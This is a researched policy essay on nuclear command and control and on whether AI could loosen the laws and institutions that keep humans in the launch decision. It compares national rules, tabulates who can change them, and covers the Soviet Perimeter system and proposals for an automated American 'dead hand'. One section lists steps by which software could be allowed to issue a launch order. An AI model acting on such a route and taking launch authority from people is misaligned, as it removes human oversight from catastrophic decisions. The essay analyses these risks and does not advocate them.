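# Whether AI could change the laws and institutions that control nuclear weapons, and what governance would prevent it

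## How are nuclear weapons controlled today?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, and send and check the order. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the American NC3 system is by far the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it is made up of 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The Department of Defense is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects replacement and upkeep to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

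Much of the new equipment is digital rather than analogue, and armed forces are introducing it as they adopt artificial intelligence. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether AI could lead governments to loosen the laws and institutions behind that promise depends a good deal on how a launch works and which parts of it a person performs.

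### From warning to launch

American planners built their system around one case, a surprise attack by Russian land-based missiles, which would take about thirty minutes to arrive. The fullest public timetable is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying command and control.

Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning teams, including those at Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, operators connect the president to a conference call between minutes four and nine, along with whichever senior advisers they can reach. Blair (2018), in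 *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes exercises and real incidents in which no adviser checked in and only the head of Strategic Command was on the line with the president.

At about minute nine, that officer briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends an option. The options are in a "black book" inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that planners cut the book down to a simple menu after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry (Knight-Boyle 2025). Strategic Command can also draw up a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because staff and lawyers have to review it.

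The United States checks any warning against two sources that rely on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar. On Blair's timetable, radar detects the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, so the president starts deliberating with only satellite data and the radar data arrives partway through.

The president has to decide by about minute seventeen. The usual estimate is that this leaves the president under ten minutes, but Blair's 2018 article gives six or less, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, gives two or three at best. The estimates seem to differ largely because they count different things. The lowest leaves out the time spent establishing whether the attack is real, while the highest includes the time the president needs to take in the warning.

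The president authenticates in seconds by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". This code only proves the president's identity. The Pentagon's war room and its alternates hold the codes that unlock the weapons. Between minutes eighteen and twenty, the war room turns the president's choice into a message of roughly 150 characters, containing the war plan, the launch time, and the authentication and unlock codes, and broadcasts it directly to the crews. The crews compare the message's codes with sealed ones in their safes, target and unlock the missiles, and turn their keys. The land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute twenty-two, about five minutes before the first Russian warheads land. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. After the order, submarines need around fifteen minutes to fire, and bombers need hours.

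The crews check the message, and if the codes match, they assume the president sent it. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

No rule obliges the president to act within this ten-minute window. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that submarines at sea would survive a first strike and that US policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and respond later. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the silos and command centres, which an attack could destroy. General Lee Butler, who once ran the strategic forces, said that in practice the military had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair found the same pressure in exercises decades later. Defenders of the option to launch quickly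 reply that it adds flexibility, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. But what the military rehearsed, as Butler and Blair described it, seems a better guide than a prediction about one person's judgment under extreme stress. Either way, the ten-minute deadline is partly a policy choice, though people who argue for giving machines more of the work usually treat it as fixed.

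### Always and never

Any nuclear command system aims to ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma, and *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) uses it to compare the nine nuclear-armed states. The two aims conflict because most devices that stop an unauthorized launch can also stop an authorized one. For example, if only the capital holds the launch code, a submarine cannot fire after the capital is destroyed, but if the crew also holds the code, they can start a war without orders.

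The United States has moved back and forth between the two. In the 1950s it had slow communications and almost no early warning, so President Eisenhower gave subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. He began in 1956 with air defence against bombers. By 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian move could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions as communications improved, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992, but Knight-Boyle notes that submarine crews cut off from their superiors still had the technical capability to launch until 1997.

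States usually place the authority to order a nuclear launch and the ability to carry it out at opposite ends of the chain of command. In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a launch, an arrangement known as sole authority. The president needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service brief. Harry Truman took this control in 1945, partly to keep it from his generals, and a 1948 National Security Council paper recorded the arrangement.

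Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president who unexpectedly demanded a strike would face questions first. Blair doubted that this is much of a check, because the order goes directly from the Pentagon to the crews, and a senior commander who objected would almost certainly be too late to stop it. The crews, in bunkers or submarines, cannot know why the order was given. That leaves a handful of officers at the command centre to question it. They have time to do so when no attack is under way, but very little during one.

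Below the president, the two-person rule requires at least two people to act at each sensitive step, so that nobody can arm or fire a weapon alone. Lewis and Tertrais find that the phrase is also used for other arrangements, such as a legally required witness beside the person giving the order, or separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. American missile crews also vote on a launch by turning their keys. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. This low threshold helps ensure that an ordered launch goes ahead, while the two keys in each crew help prevent an unauthorized one.

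Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. The United States has used them since the 1960s, and Lewis and Tertrais list Russia, France and Pakistan as also known to have such controls. The locks protect against a thief or a rogue crew, but not against a government that holds the codes.

### Who decides elsewhere

Outside the United States, the public record is incomplete and some of it is old. According to War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence analysis, presidential systems tend to treat nuclear use as one person's decision, while in parliamentary systems the prime minister is expected to decide with colleagues, even where the law would allow the prime minister to act alone.

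In France, too, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and in Britain the prime minister has the legal authority to do so. British prime ministers also write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of AI and the modernisation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

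Accounts of Russia's system differ. War on the Rocks describes it as close to the American model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, in a system designed so that no single person can issue the launch command. Outsiders do not know whether all three must take part. Both accounts may be right if the first describes who makes the political decision and the second describes how the launch command is issued.

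India and Pakistan both give councils authority over nuclear launches. In India, only a political council under the prime minister can authorise a nuclear strike, as Euronews (2017) reported, and the prime minister makes the final decision. Pakistan's council seeks consensus but can order a launch by majority vote if it doesn't reach one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The public knows least about how China controls its nuclear weapons. A Chinese military text from 2004 suggests that the Central Military Commission, or possibly its chairman alone, has authority over their use, though later reforms may have changed that. As of 2017, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which gave the commission time to deliberate. In an official statement reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), China says it is improving its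 early warning, command and control, and capacity for rapid response. Rapid response is harder when warheads are stored separately, so the time for deliberation may be shrinking.

### Where AI could enter

AI could support human decisions in the launch sequence or make some of them itself. Decision-support software gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a person, who then decides. In a delegated decision, the system's output triggers the next step without needing a person's approval. The table shows where both fall on the American launch timetable.

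| Step | Minutes after enemy launch | What AI could do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0–1 and 10–15 | Pick missiles out of clutter and hand tracking from one sensor to another | Decision support |
| Warning | 1–9 | Merge the data and estimate whether the attack is real | Decision support |
| Planning | Mostly years ahead | Match weapons to targets and draft new options quickly | Decision support |
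| Advice | 9–17 | Forecast consequences and rank the options | Decision support, at its closest to the choice itself |
| Decision | By 17 | Choose whether and how to strike | Delegated decision |
| Communications | Throughout, above all 18–20 | Route messages around damage or jamming and flag tampering | Technical support |
| Execution | 20–27 | Check codes and weapon status, or arm and fire without a crew | Support while crews turn the keys, delegated if they do not |

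AI is most likely to be introduced in the upper rows. Dumbacher expects most American upgrades to be plain digital replacements, with planning, the merging of intelligence data and early warning as the probable exceptions. In 2025 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of bringing it into the nuclear systems architecture. His statement is in some tension with *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), in which Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan was more worried about adjacent systems. For example, an intelligence report written with a language model can shape a nuclear briefing without anyone at the briefing knowing that a model was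 used.

Few specialists want to keep AI entirely out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chris McGuire, a former White House official who pressed for a US commitment on AI in NC3 in 2021, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong in *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. McGuire thinks AI should help with warning and detection, but the president must keep the choice to launch. In the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US committed to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person has approved it. The commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Because it includes "informing", it applies to decision support as well as to carrying out the president's orders. It requires a person at those steps but does not rule out software that assists them.

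Whether decision support makes the system safer depends largely on how the time it saves is used. Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more people. The same speed could also shorten deliberation if commanders come to expect an answer as soon as the software presents the question. Hays notes that the coded locks were built to slow the process so that people could check again, and a system designed for speed works against that purpose. When a president has six minutes, one assessment and one recommended option, there is much less difference between supporting the decision and delegating it than the separate categories suggest.

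Full delegation is rarer, and the usual example is the Soviet dead-hand system, built to ensure retaliation if the leadership had died. To delegate fully today, a state would have to change a rule, a procedure or a machine. Claims about how AI might affect such a change are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

One claim is that a government may loosen its own rules, which can happen without AI, as Eisenhower's predelegation shows. A further claim is that AI may help cause the loosening, for example by making attacks faster or by making automation look reliable enough to trust. Supporting this claim requires evidence that AI affected what officials chose, not just that it was present at the time. The most ambitious claim is that AI may loosen the rules itself, by influencing or taking over the process that makes them. This would require evidence about what AI systems can do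 to the people and institutions that write the rules, in addition to evidence that governments change their minds.

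## Which national rules keep a human in the launch decision, and who can change them?

How easily a government could loosen its nuclear launch rules depends on who made each rule and who can undo it. In the United States, the Constitution puts a person in command of the armed forces, and amending it normally takes years. Congress has enacted one sentence about AI and nuclear launch. The rest is executive policy, which a president or defence secretary can rewrite without a vote. The most explicit policy, a prohibition the Biden administration issued in October 2024, lasted less than twenty months.

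### The Constitution and the statutes

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and only a natural-born citizen aged at least thirty-five can be president, so software cannot hold the command. But the Constitution has no rule about how a president must give an order, or how far in advance. In the 1950s, without a vote in Congress, Eisenhower gave officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons. No president is known to have given such permission to a machine, so whether the Constitution allows it is an open question.

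Congress makes rules for the armed forces and controls their funding, although lawyers dispute how far it could bind a president's nuclear decisions. On nuclear policy, it has often required only notice. FedLexGraph's *Chapter 24*, an unofficial copy of the US Code's chapter on nuclear posture, lists the notice periods. Under section 491, the president must report to Congress at least 60 days before implementing a nuclear employment strategy that differs from the current one, and must describe the changes to strategy, plans and options. Withdrawing nuclear forces from Europe requires 120 days' notice, and changing the structure of the strategic delivery forces requires 180. None of these changes needs Congress's approval. No notice period in the chapter specifically covers removing a person from the launch sequence, and a president who considered that a change of procedure rather than strategy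 might conclude that the 60-day requirement did not apply.

Some members of Congress could also learn of a change through regular reports and briefings. In every even-numbered year, four officials, including the head of Strategic Command, assess the safety and reliability of the delivery systems and the nuclear command and control system, and the defence committees receive their reports the following March. Until the end of 2032, senior defence officials must also brief the armed services committees every quarter on cyber intrusions and anomalies in the command system. Much of this information is classified, so committee members could learn of a change but be unable to discuss it in public.

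Congress has not protected the human role in a launch as firmly as it has protected the size of the missile force. Every year from fiscal year 2017, it barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, moved that minimum into the permanent code and added a minimum of 450 launch facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Only a new act can now lower or remove either minimum.

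### What Section 1638 forbids

Congress did enact Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force, that AI could help with early warning, communications and planning if the armed forces use it carefully. A "statement of policy" follows. It is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress listed three ways this could happen. AI could affect how the weapons function, affect how crews check that a message really comes from the command authorities, or weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

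The section is a statement of policy with little that a court could enforce, because Congress gave no official a duty under it, attached no penalty and withheld no money. Congress also wrote "should" rather than "shall", the word drafters use to create a duty. AGORA's summary describes the section as requiring that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards, which is stronger than what Congress passed.

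Officials can argue about what counts as "compromise". An administration could claim that a well-tested system preserves the safeguards or improves them. The section also doesn't define artificial intelligence, so it might not cover a simple automatic trigger that connects sensors to a transmitter through a few fixed rules, even though such a trigger would remove people from the launch decision just as completely.

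"Positive human actions" are deliberate steps that people must take for an order to be carried out. Congress did not specify how many steps, at what point, or by whom, so two officers turning keys in a bunker would seem to qualify. The actions come "in execution of" a presidential decision, which means after it, so Section 1638 does not cover how the president reaches the decision. It would not stop a president from choosing among options that software had ranked, on a warning that software had assessed. It also sets no limit on how long before an attack the president may decide.

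Strictly speaking, the section forbids nothing. It has some value because a president cannot rescind it alone, and because officers, government lawyers and congressional committees can cite it. A launch system with no human step between the decision and the missile would plainly contradict declared national policy, and someone in the government would have to explain the contradiction.

### What is left of the executive promises

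The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits to keeping a human in the loop for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. This commitment was never law, but it goes further than Section 1638 because it also covers the steps that inform the president's decision.

The Biden commitment's standing became doubtful in March 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a formal posture review because the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He meant the 2018 review, which predates the Biden commitment by four years. The 2026 National Defense Strategy did not settle the matter. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* points out that the strategy has little detail on nuclear posture. The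 2022 review therefore remains the last formal one, but the officials now in charge prefer the 2018 review.

Two months later the same administration renewed the promise in a national report, which it announced at the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the report's commitment to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear use.

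The wording differs slightly from that of 2022, which covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision. The new text drops "critical", which had allowed officials to judge that a given step did not matter enough to need a person. It also drops "all actions", so one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The difference may be no more than drafting. But the "informing" half of the promise already matters in practice. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, who told a House panel in March 2026 that AI had become integral to his command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. Neither version of the promise specifies how much of that AI output a person has to check.

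In October 2024, the Biden administration repeated the substance of the posture review as an instruction to agencies. A framework published alongside National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed on AI in national security, barred government agencies from certain uses of AI. These included removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

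On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was the main public guidance associated with NSM-25, so the phrase very likely covers it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and a burden on American adoption of AI. The privacy group EPIC headlined its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

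The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The nearest thing to a rule about human control is its definition of the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority. A lawyer could argue from the word "individuals" that humans must keep control, though the argument would not be strong. The president ordered the defence secretary to revise Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, so that AI systems respect that chain. The president also ordered a classified annex and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, both due within 90 days, by early September. Either could contain a nuclear limit, but the public would have no way of knowing about one in the annex. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, as the text kept by the American Presidency Project shows, but the Biden administration published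 its nuclear prohibition.

Section 1638 still stands, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The posture review can hardly be guidance associated with NSM-25, which came two years later, and the memorandum does not withdraw the promise made in May. So the United States still promises to keep a human in the loop, but no known public order forbids its agencies to remove one.

Opinions differ on how much that loss matters. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argues that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate" and wants legislation and binding agreements. The record since 2022 is somewhat reassuring. An administration that scrapped its predecessor's AI rules still repeated the nuclear promise to the treaty's other members, which suggests that both political parties accept the commitment. It is weaker evidence of what a government would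 do in a crisis, or if it became convinced that a rival had automated first.

### Directives and classified procedures

Crews and engineers work under the Department of Defense's rules on "nuclear surety", its term for the measures that keep its weapons safe, secure and under control. Its surety directive, 3150.02, requires safeguards against anyone deliberately arming or launching a weapon, except under an emergency war order or at the direction of competent authority. More detailed manuals apply the two-person rule. These rules are meant to ensure that an order is authorised. If a president made software part of the authorised process, a message from that software would count as authorised unless the rules also specified that competent authority means a person. The defence secretary can amend the directive without asking Congress.

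Nuclear employment guidance, in which the president and the defence secretary tell commanders what to plan for and what they may do, is more secret. Colby announced a review of it in August 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reported from an audio recording that he said the review would cover the responsibilities of the head of Strategic Command and the authorities of the defence secretary, and that the public would not see the result. He also said he had no change of policy to announce. Nothing public connects the review with AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force.

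Still, a government would record a delegation of authority in a document about who may do what in a nuclear war, and this one is changing out of public view. The previous administration was a little more open, and its Department of Defense issued a report on its nuclear employment strategy in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes from that report.

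### Britain, France, Russia and China

In an August 2022 paper for that year's treaty conference, Britain and France joined the United States in promising to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Britain had already promised, in its defence AI strategy that June, to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. The word "political" covers the prime minister's role but leaves open what happens further down the chain of command. France cited the joint 2022 commitment in its report for the 2026 conference.

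Neither promise is based on a statute about AI. In Britain, the prime minister's authority over nuclear weapons comes from the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name, and a new prime minister could drop the promise without a vote in Parliament. In France, a decree gives the president the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The government can amend a decree without parliament, though it would normally have to publish the change. It could abandon the promise without amending the decree, because the promise is only a diplomatic statement.

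Russia made its clearest statement in its report for the 2026 conference. The report says that under Russia's military doctrine and its principles on nuclear deterrence, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and that human involvement and judgment are decisive. It calls this approach an absolute constant. *Messages from Moscow*, a Strategic Simplicity newsletter post that translates the passage, says its author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. However, the president approves both documents by decree, and Vladimir Putin revised the deterrence principles in 2024. The word "decisive" is also loose enough that it could arguably cover a leader who switches on an automatic system at the start of a crisis. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia opposed using the tighter phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because, it said,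 international law has no clear definition of it.

China's promises are narrower than the Western ones. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention the information used to make that decision or the steps that follow it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that existing initiatives leave the risks of AI decision support largely unaddressed, and the Chinese wording is a good example. In a white paper a year later, China said of weapons in general that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. No public Chinese rule shows how the Central Military Commission would apply these requirements to a launch, or who could change the procedure.

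India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

### Who can change each rule

The table gives the shortest time in which each government could change the rule on paper. Rebuilding equipment and retraining crews would take longer.

| Rule | Who can change it | Whose consent is needed | Shortest time | Would the public know? |
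|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential command, US Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states | Months at the very least | Yes |
| Section 1638 | Congress | The president, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto | Days in theory, in practice the next yearly defence act | Yes |
| Duty to report a new employment strategy 60 days ahead | Congress | The same | The same | Yes, though the reports themselves can be secret |
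| US human-in-the-loop promise of 2022, renewed in May 2026 | The president, or officials acting for the president | Nobody's | One day | Only if the administration announces it |
| Prohibition in the October 2024 framework | President Trump ended it in June 2026 | Nobody's | One signature | Yes, but any replacement may be classified |
| US employment guidance | The president and defence secretary | Nobody's, but Congress receives a report | 60 days if the strategy changes, otherwise one day | Probably not |
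| US surety directive | The defence secretary | Nobody's outside the executive | Days | Usually, since the department publishes most directives |
| US launch procedures and control of the codes | The president, defence secretary and commanders | Nobody's outside the executive | Days | No |
| British promise | The prime minister | Nobody's in law, the cabinet's by custom | One day | Only if the government announces it |
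| French promise | The president | Nobody's | One day | Only if the government announces it |
| French decree on the order to use nuclear weapons | The president and ministers | No vote in parliament | Days | Normally yes |
| Russian doctrine and deterrence principles | The president | Nobody's | One day | Only if the Kremlin publishes the new text |
| Chinese launch procedures | The party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |

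The rules that are hardest to change are also the vaguest about AI. The Constitution doesn't mention it and Section 1638 has one sentence on it, while a leader can drop the clearest commitments in a day.

### What it would take to let software issue a launch order

Suppose a president wanted software to send the launch order if sensors confirmed a large attack and nobody could reach the president or a successor. Under current rules, the administration would need to take roughly these steps.

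1. The president signs a classified directive that gives the order in advance and states the conditions. Nobody else has to consent.
2. Government lawyers decide whether the directive changes the employment strategy. If it does, the president reports to Congress and waits 60 days. If they call it a matter of procedure, there is no wait.
3. The administration withdraws the human-in-the-loop promise or reinterprets it. It could claim that the president was the human in the loop on the day of signing.
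4. The defence secretary amends the surety rules and the war room's procedures so that a message can go out without an officer composing it. The department might also have to revise or waive its policy on autonomous weapons.
5. Engineers connect the warning software to the system that formats and broadcasts launch orders, and give it access to the authentication and unlock codes that the war room holds.

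Nothing in the silos would have to change for a program to order a launch. The crews act on any message with matching codes, so they would turn their keys without knowing that a program had sent it.

Section 1638 might not prohibit software from starting a launch message under a decision the president made months earlier, because the crews would still turn their keys, and key turns are positive human actions in execution of that decision. But Congress also listed the validation of communications from command authorities, and when a crew validates a message that software started, no command authority has communicated with it at that moment. This second reading seems closer to what Congress meant. However, the section is a policy statement, and the executive branch would settle a dispute over its meaning for itself, probably in a classified memo. Removing the crews as well would be much harder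 to reconcile with the text.

Few legal obstacles remain. The 60-day report is required, but it gives Congress only time to object, and the lawyers might find a way around it. There is also a serious constitutional question, but it is unclear who could bring it before a court, or who outside the government would know there was anything to challenge. The strongest legal limit is money, because the department can spend only what Congress appropriates, for the purposes Congress approves. That limit is weaker while the department is replacing much of the command system, because a modest piece of software could fit within a programme Congress already funds.

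The other obstacles are practical and may well be larger. Someone has to build the connection between the warning software and the codes, test it against false alarms, and persuade the people who run the war room to accept it. That could take years and involve many people, any of whom might object, delay or talk to a member of Congress. An officer who refused to make the connection could cite Section 1638, but the department's lawyers could answer that the connection complies because the crews still turn their keys.

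## Why would a government automate nuclear launch, and has any done so?

No public evidence shows that any government has handed the whole launch decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a dead-hand system that could pass launch authority to a lower-level official if contact with the leadership was lost. Decades earlier, Eisenhower had given some American commanders similar authority in writing. Both governments made these arrangements without AI, to be sure they could retaliate after a surprise attack.

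Leaders may want to automate launch because they fear that a surprise attack would leave them too little time to decide, or would kill everyone with the authority to decide. A system built for the first case has to order a launch based on sensor data, before anything has exploded, while one built for the second can wait until it detects nuclear explosions and communications have failed. Waiting is much safer, because a sensor fault is far more likely to look like a missile launch than like a nuclear explosion on home soil.

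A government might also automate to make a threat believable. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe when retaliation would destroy the leader's own. A machine programmed to fire when an enemy crosses a line would fire regardless of the retaliation. This motive is the most troubling, because the threat could help a state invade its neighbour as well as defend itself.

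### Eisenhower's advance permission

Eisenhower relied on people to deal with the risk that an attack would come with little warning and kill or cut off the country's leaders. In the 1950s he authorized officers in advance to use nuclear weapons under conditions he set, and left them to judge whether those conditions were met.

Kennedy's adviser Bundy worried about that officer's judgment, but some strategists think the danger can be useful. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction*, a paper on automated nuclear threats, that giving launch authority to someone less likely to be deterred by retaliation can make a threat more credible, though it also raises the risk of a rogue launch.

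Predelegation also shows that governments can tighten launch rules once the reason for loosening them has weakened, though the United States seems to have taken about thirty years to do it.

### Perimeter

Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as semi-autonomous. Once someone activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

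On this account, the leadership had to switch Perimeter on, and the official in the bunker had to order the launch. Perimeter was a form of predelegation that automated the step in between, determining whether the conditions for using the advance permission had been met. Eisenhower had left that judgment to his commanders.

Other accounts give the official less prominence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, have written about Perimeter as a possible model for the United States. Their 2019 article, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cites David Hoffman's history of the system, which says it became "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership gave the order. Their 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes the final stage without mentioning an official in a bunker. Missiles carrying transmitters would take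 off and broadcast authorisation codes to the surviving nuclear forces, which would then launch.

The accounts may be compatible if the official gave the order and everything after it was automatic. But only the official's step separates Perimeter from a fully automatic system, and it is unclear how much of a check it would have been. Someone underground with evidence of nuclear explosions and no contact with Moscow would have had very little information to justify refusing. The public accounts also do not establish whether the official had any discretion or was required to launch.

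Specialists also disagree about what Perimeter was for. It may have been meant to deter the United States from targeting the Soviet leadership, or to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait out an attack and still retaliate. It could have done both, but only deterrence required the Americans to know about it. If it reassured Soviet leaders, it may have made the Cold War a little safer, because a leader who is sure of retaliating has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. It is also unclear whether Perimeter still works. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it does and that Russia has improved it, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

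The United States never built an equivalent, although it automated parts of its warning and communications systems from the 1950s onwards. According to Lowther and McGiffin, early B-52 bombers had a cruder device that would have detonated their bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

Russia and the United States may differ more because of their fears than their principles. ChinaTalk introduces its episode on AI and nuclear weapons by saying that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), argues that automation will tempt states that fear a strike on their leadership, and that forces able to survive a first strike would reduce the temptation. If so, a state's interest in a dead hand depends more on how safe it thinks its submarines,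 mobile missiles and leaders are than on how good its AI is.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States now has reason to share the Soviet fear. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes, half as long as a land-based one. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low, follow indirect routes and could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. Lowther and McGiffin estimate that the president has at most six minutes to decide, and they expect that time to shrink until it is too short to decide on a response.

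They consider three remedies that don't involve AI. The United States could make its missiles mobile and accept a first strike before responding, but many Americans would die. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own missiles close enough to put Russia and China under the same time pressure, hoping to force them to negotiate, but the plan would fail if either country refused.

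Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed this up as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than that summary suggests. They conceded that AI's failures were numerous and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They also wrote that their main concern was shrinking decision time, whether or not the United States chose AI as the answer.

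The follow-up article in War on the Rocks is firmer and more detailed. Under its proposal, a newly elected president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than today's system does and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the system would itself authorise the response chosen for the closest scenario. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Wherever the system used AI, several differently built algorithms would have to agree before the data passed to the next stage, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

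Manual mode has some merit. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. A president might therefore face the decision for the first time in a real attack. Making presidents think through the options in peacetime seems sensible with or without AI.

Automatic mode is much harder to defend because it delegates decisions to software. The software decides whether a real attack is under way and which of the attacks imagined in advance it most resembles, and there may be no good match for an accidental launch or a strike by an unexpected country. Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has already chosen the responses, but the president chose them for the imagined attacks.

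Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce errors only if their errors were largely independent. All would depend on the same sensors, and since nobody has data from a nuclear war, their designers would probably train them on similar simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an enemy would try to manipulate the data, and that researchers have found it very hard to make AI systems robust against deliberate manipulation.

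Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the threat itself in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He points out that Avangard, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives the American president more time. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but can't get near Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He thinks Russia is building these weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin has said publicly. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but they could do so during the Cold War too.

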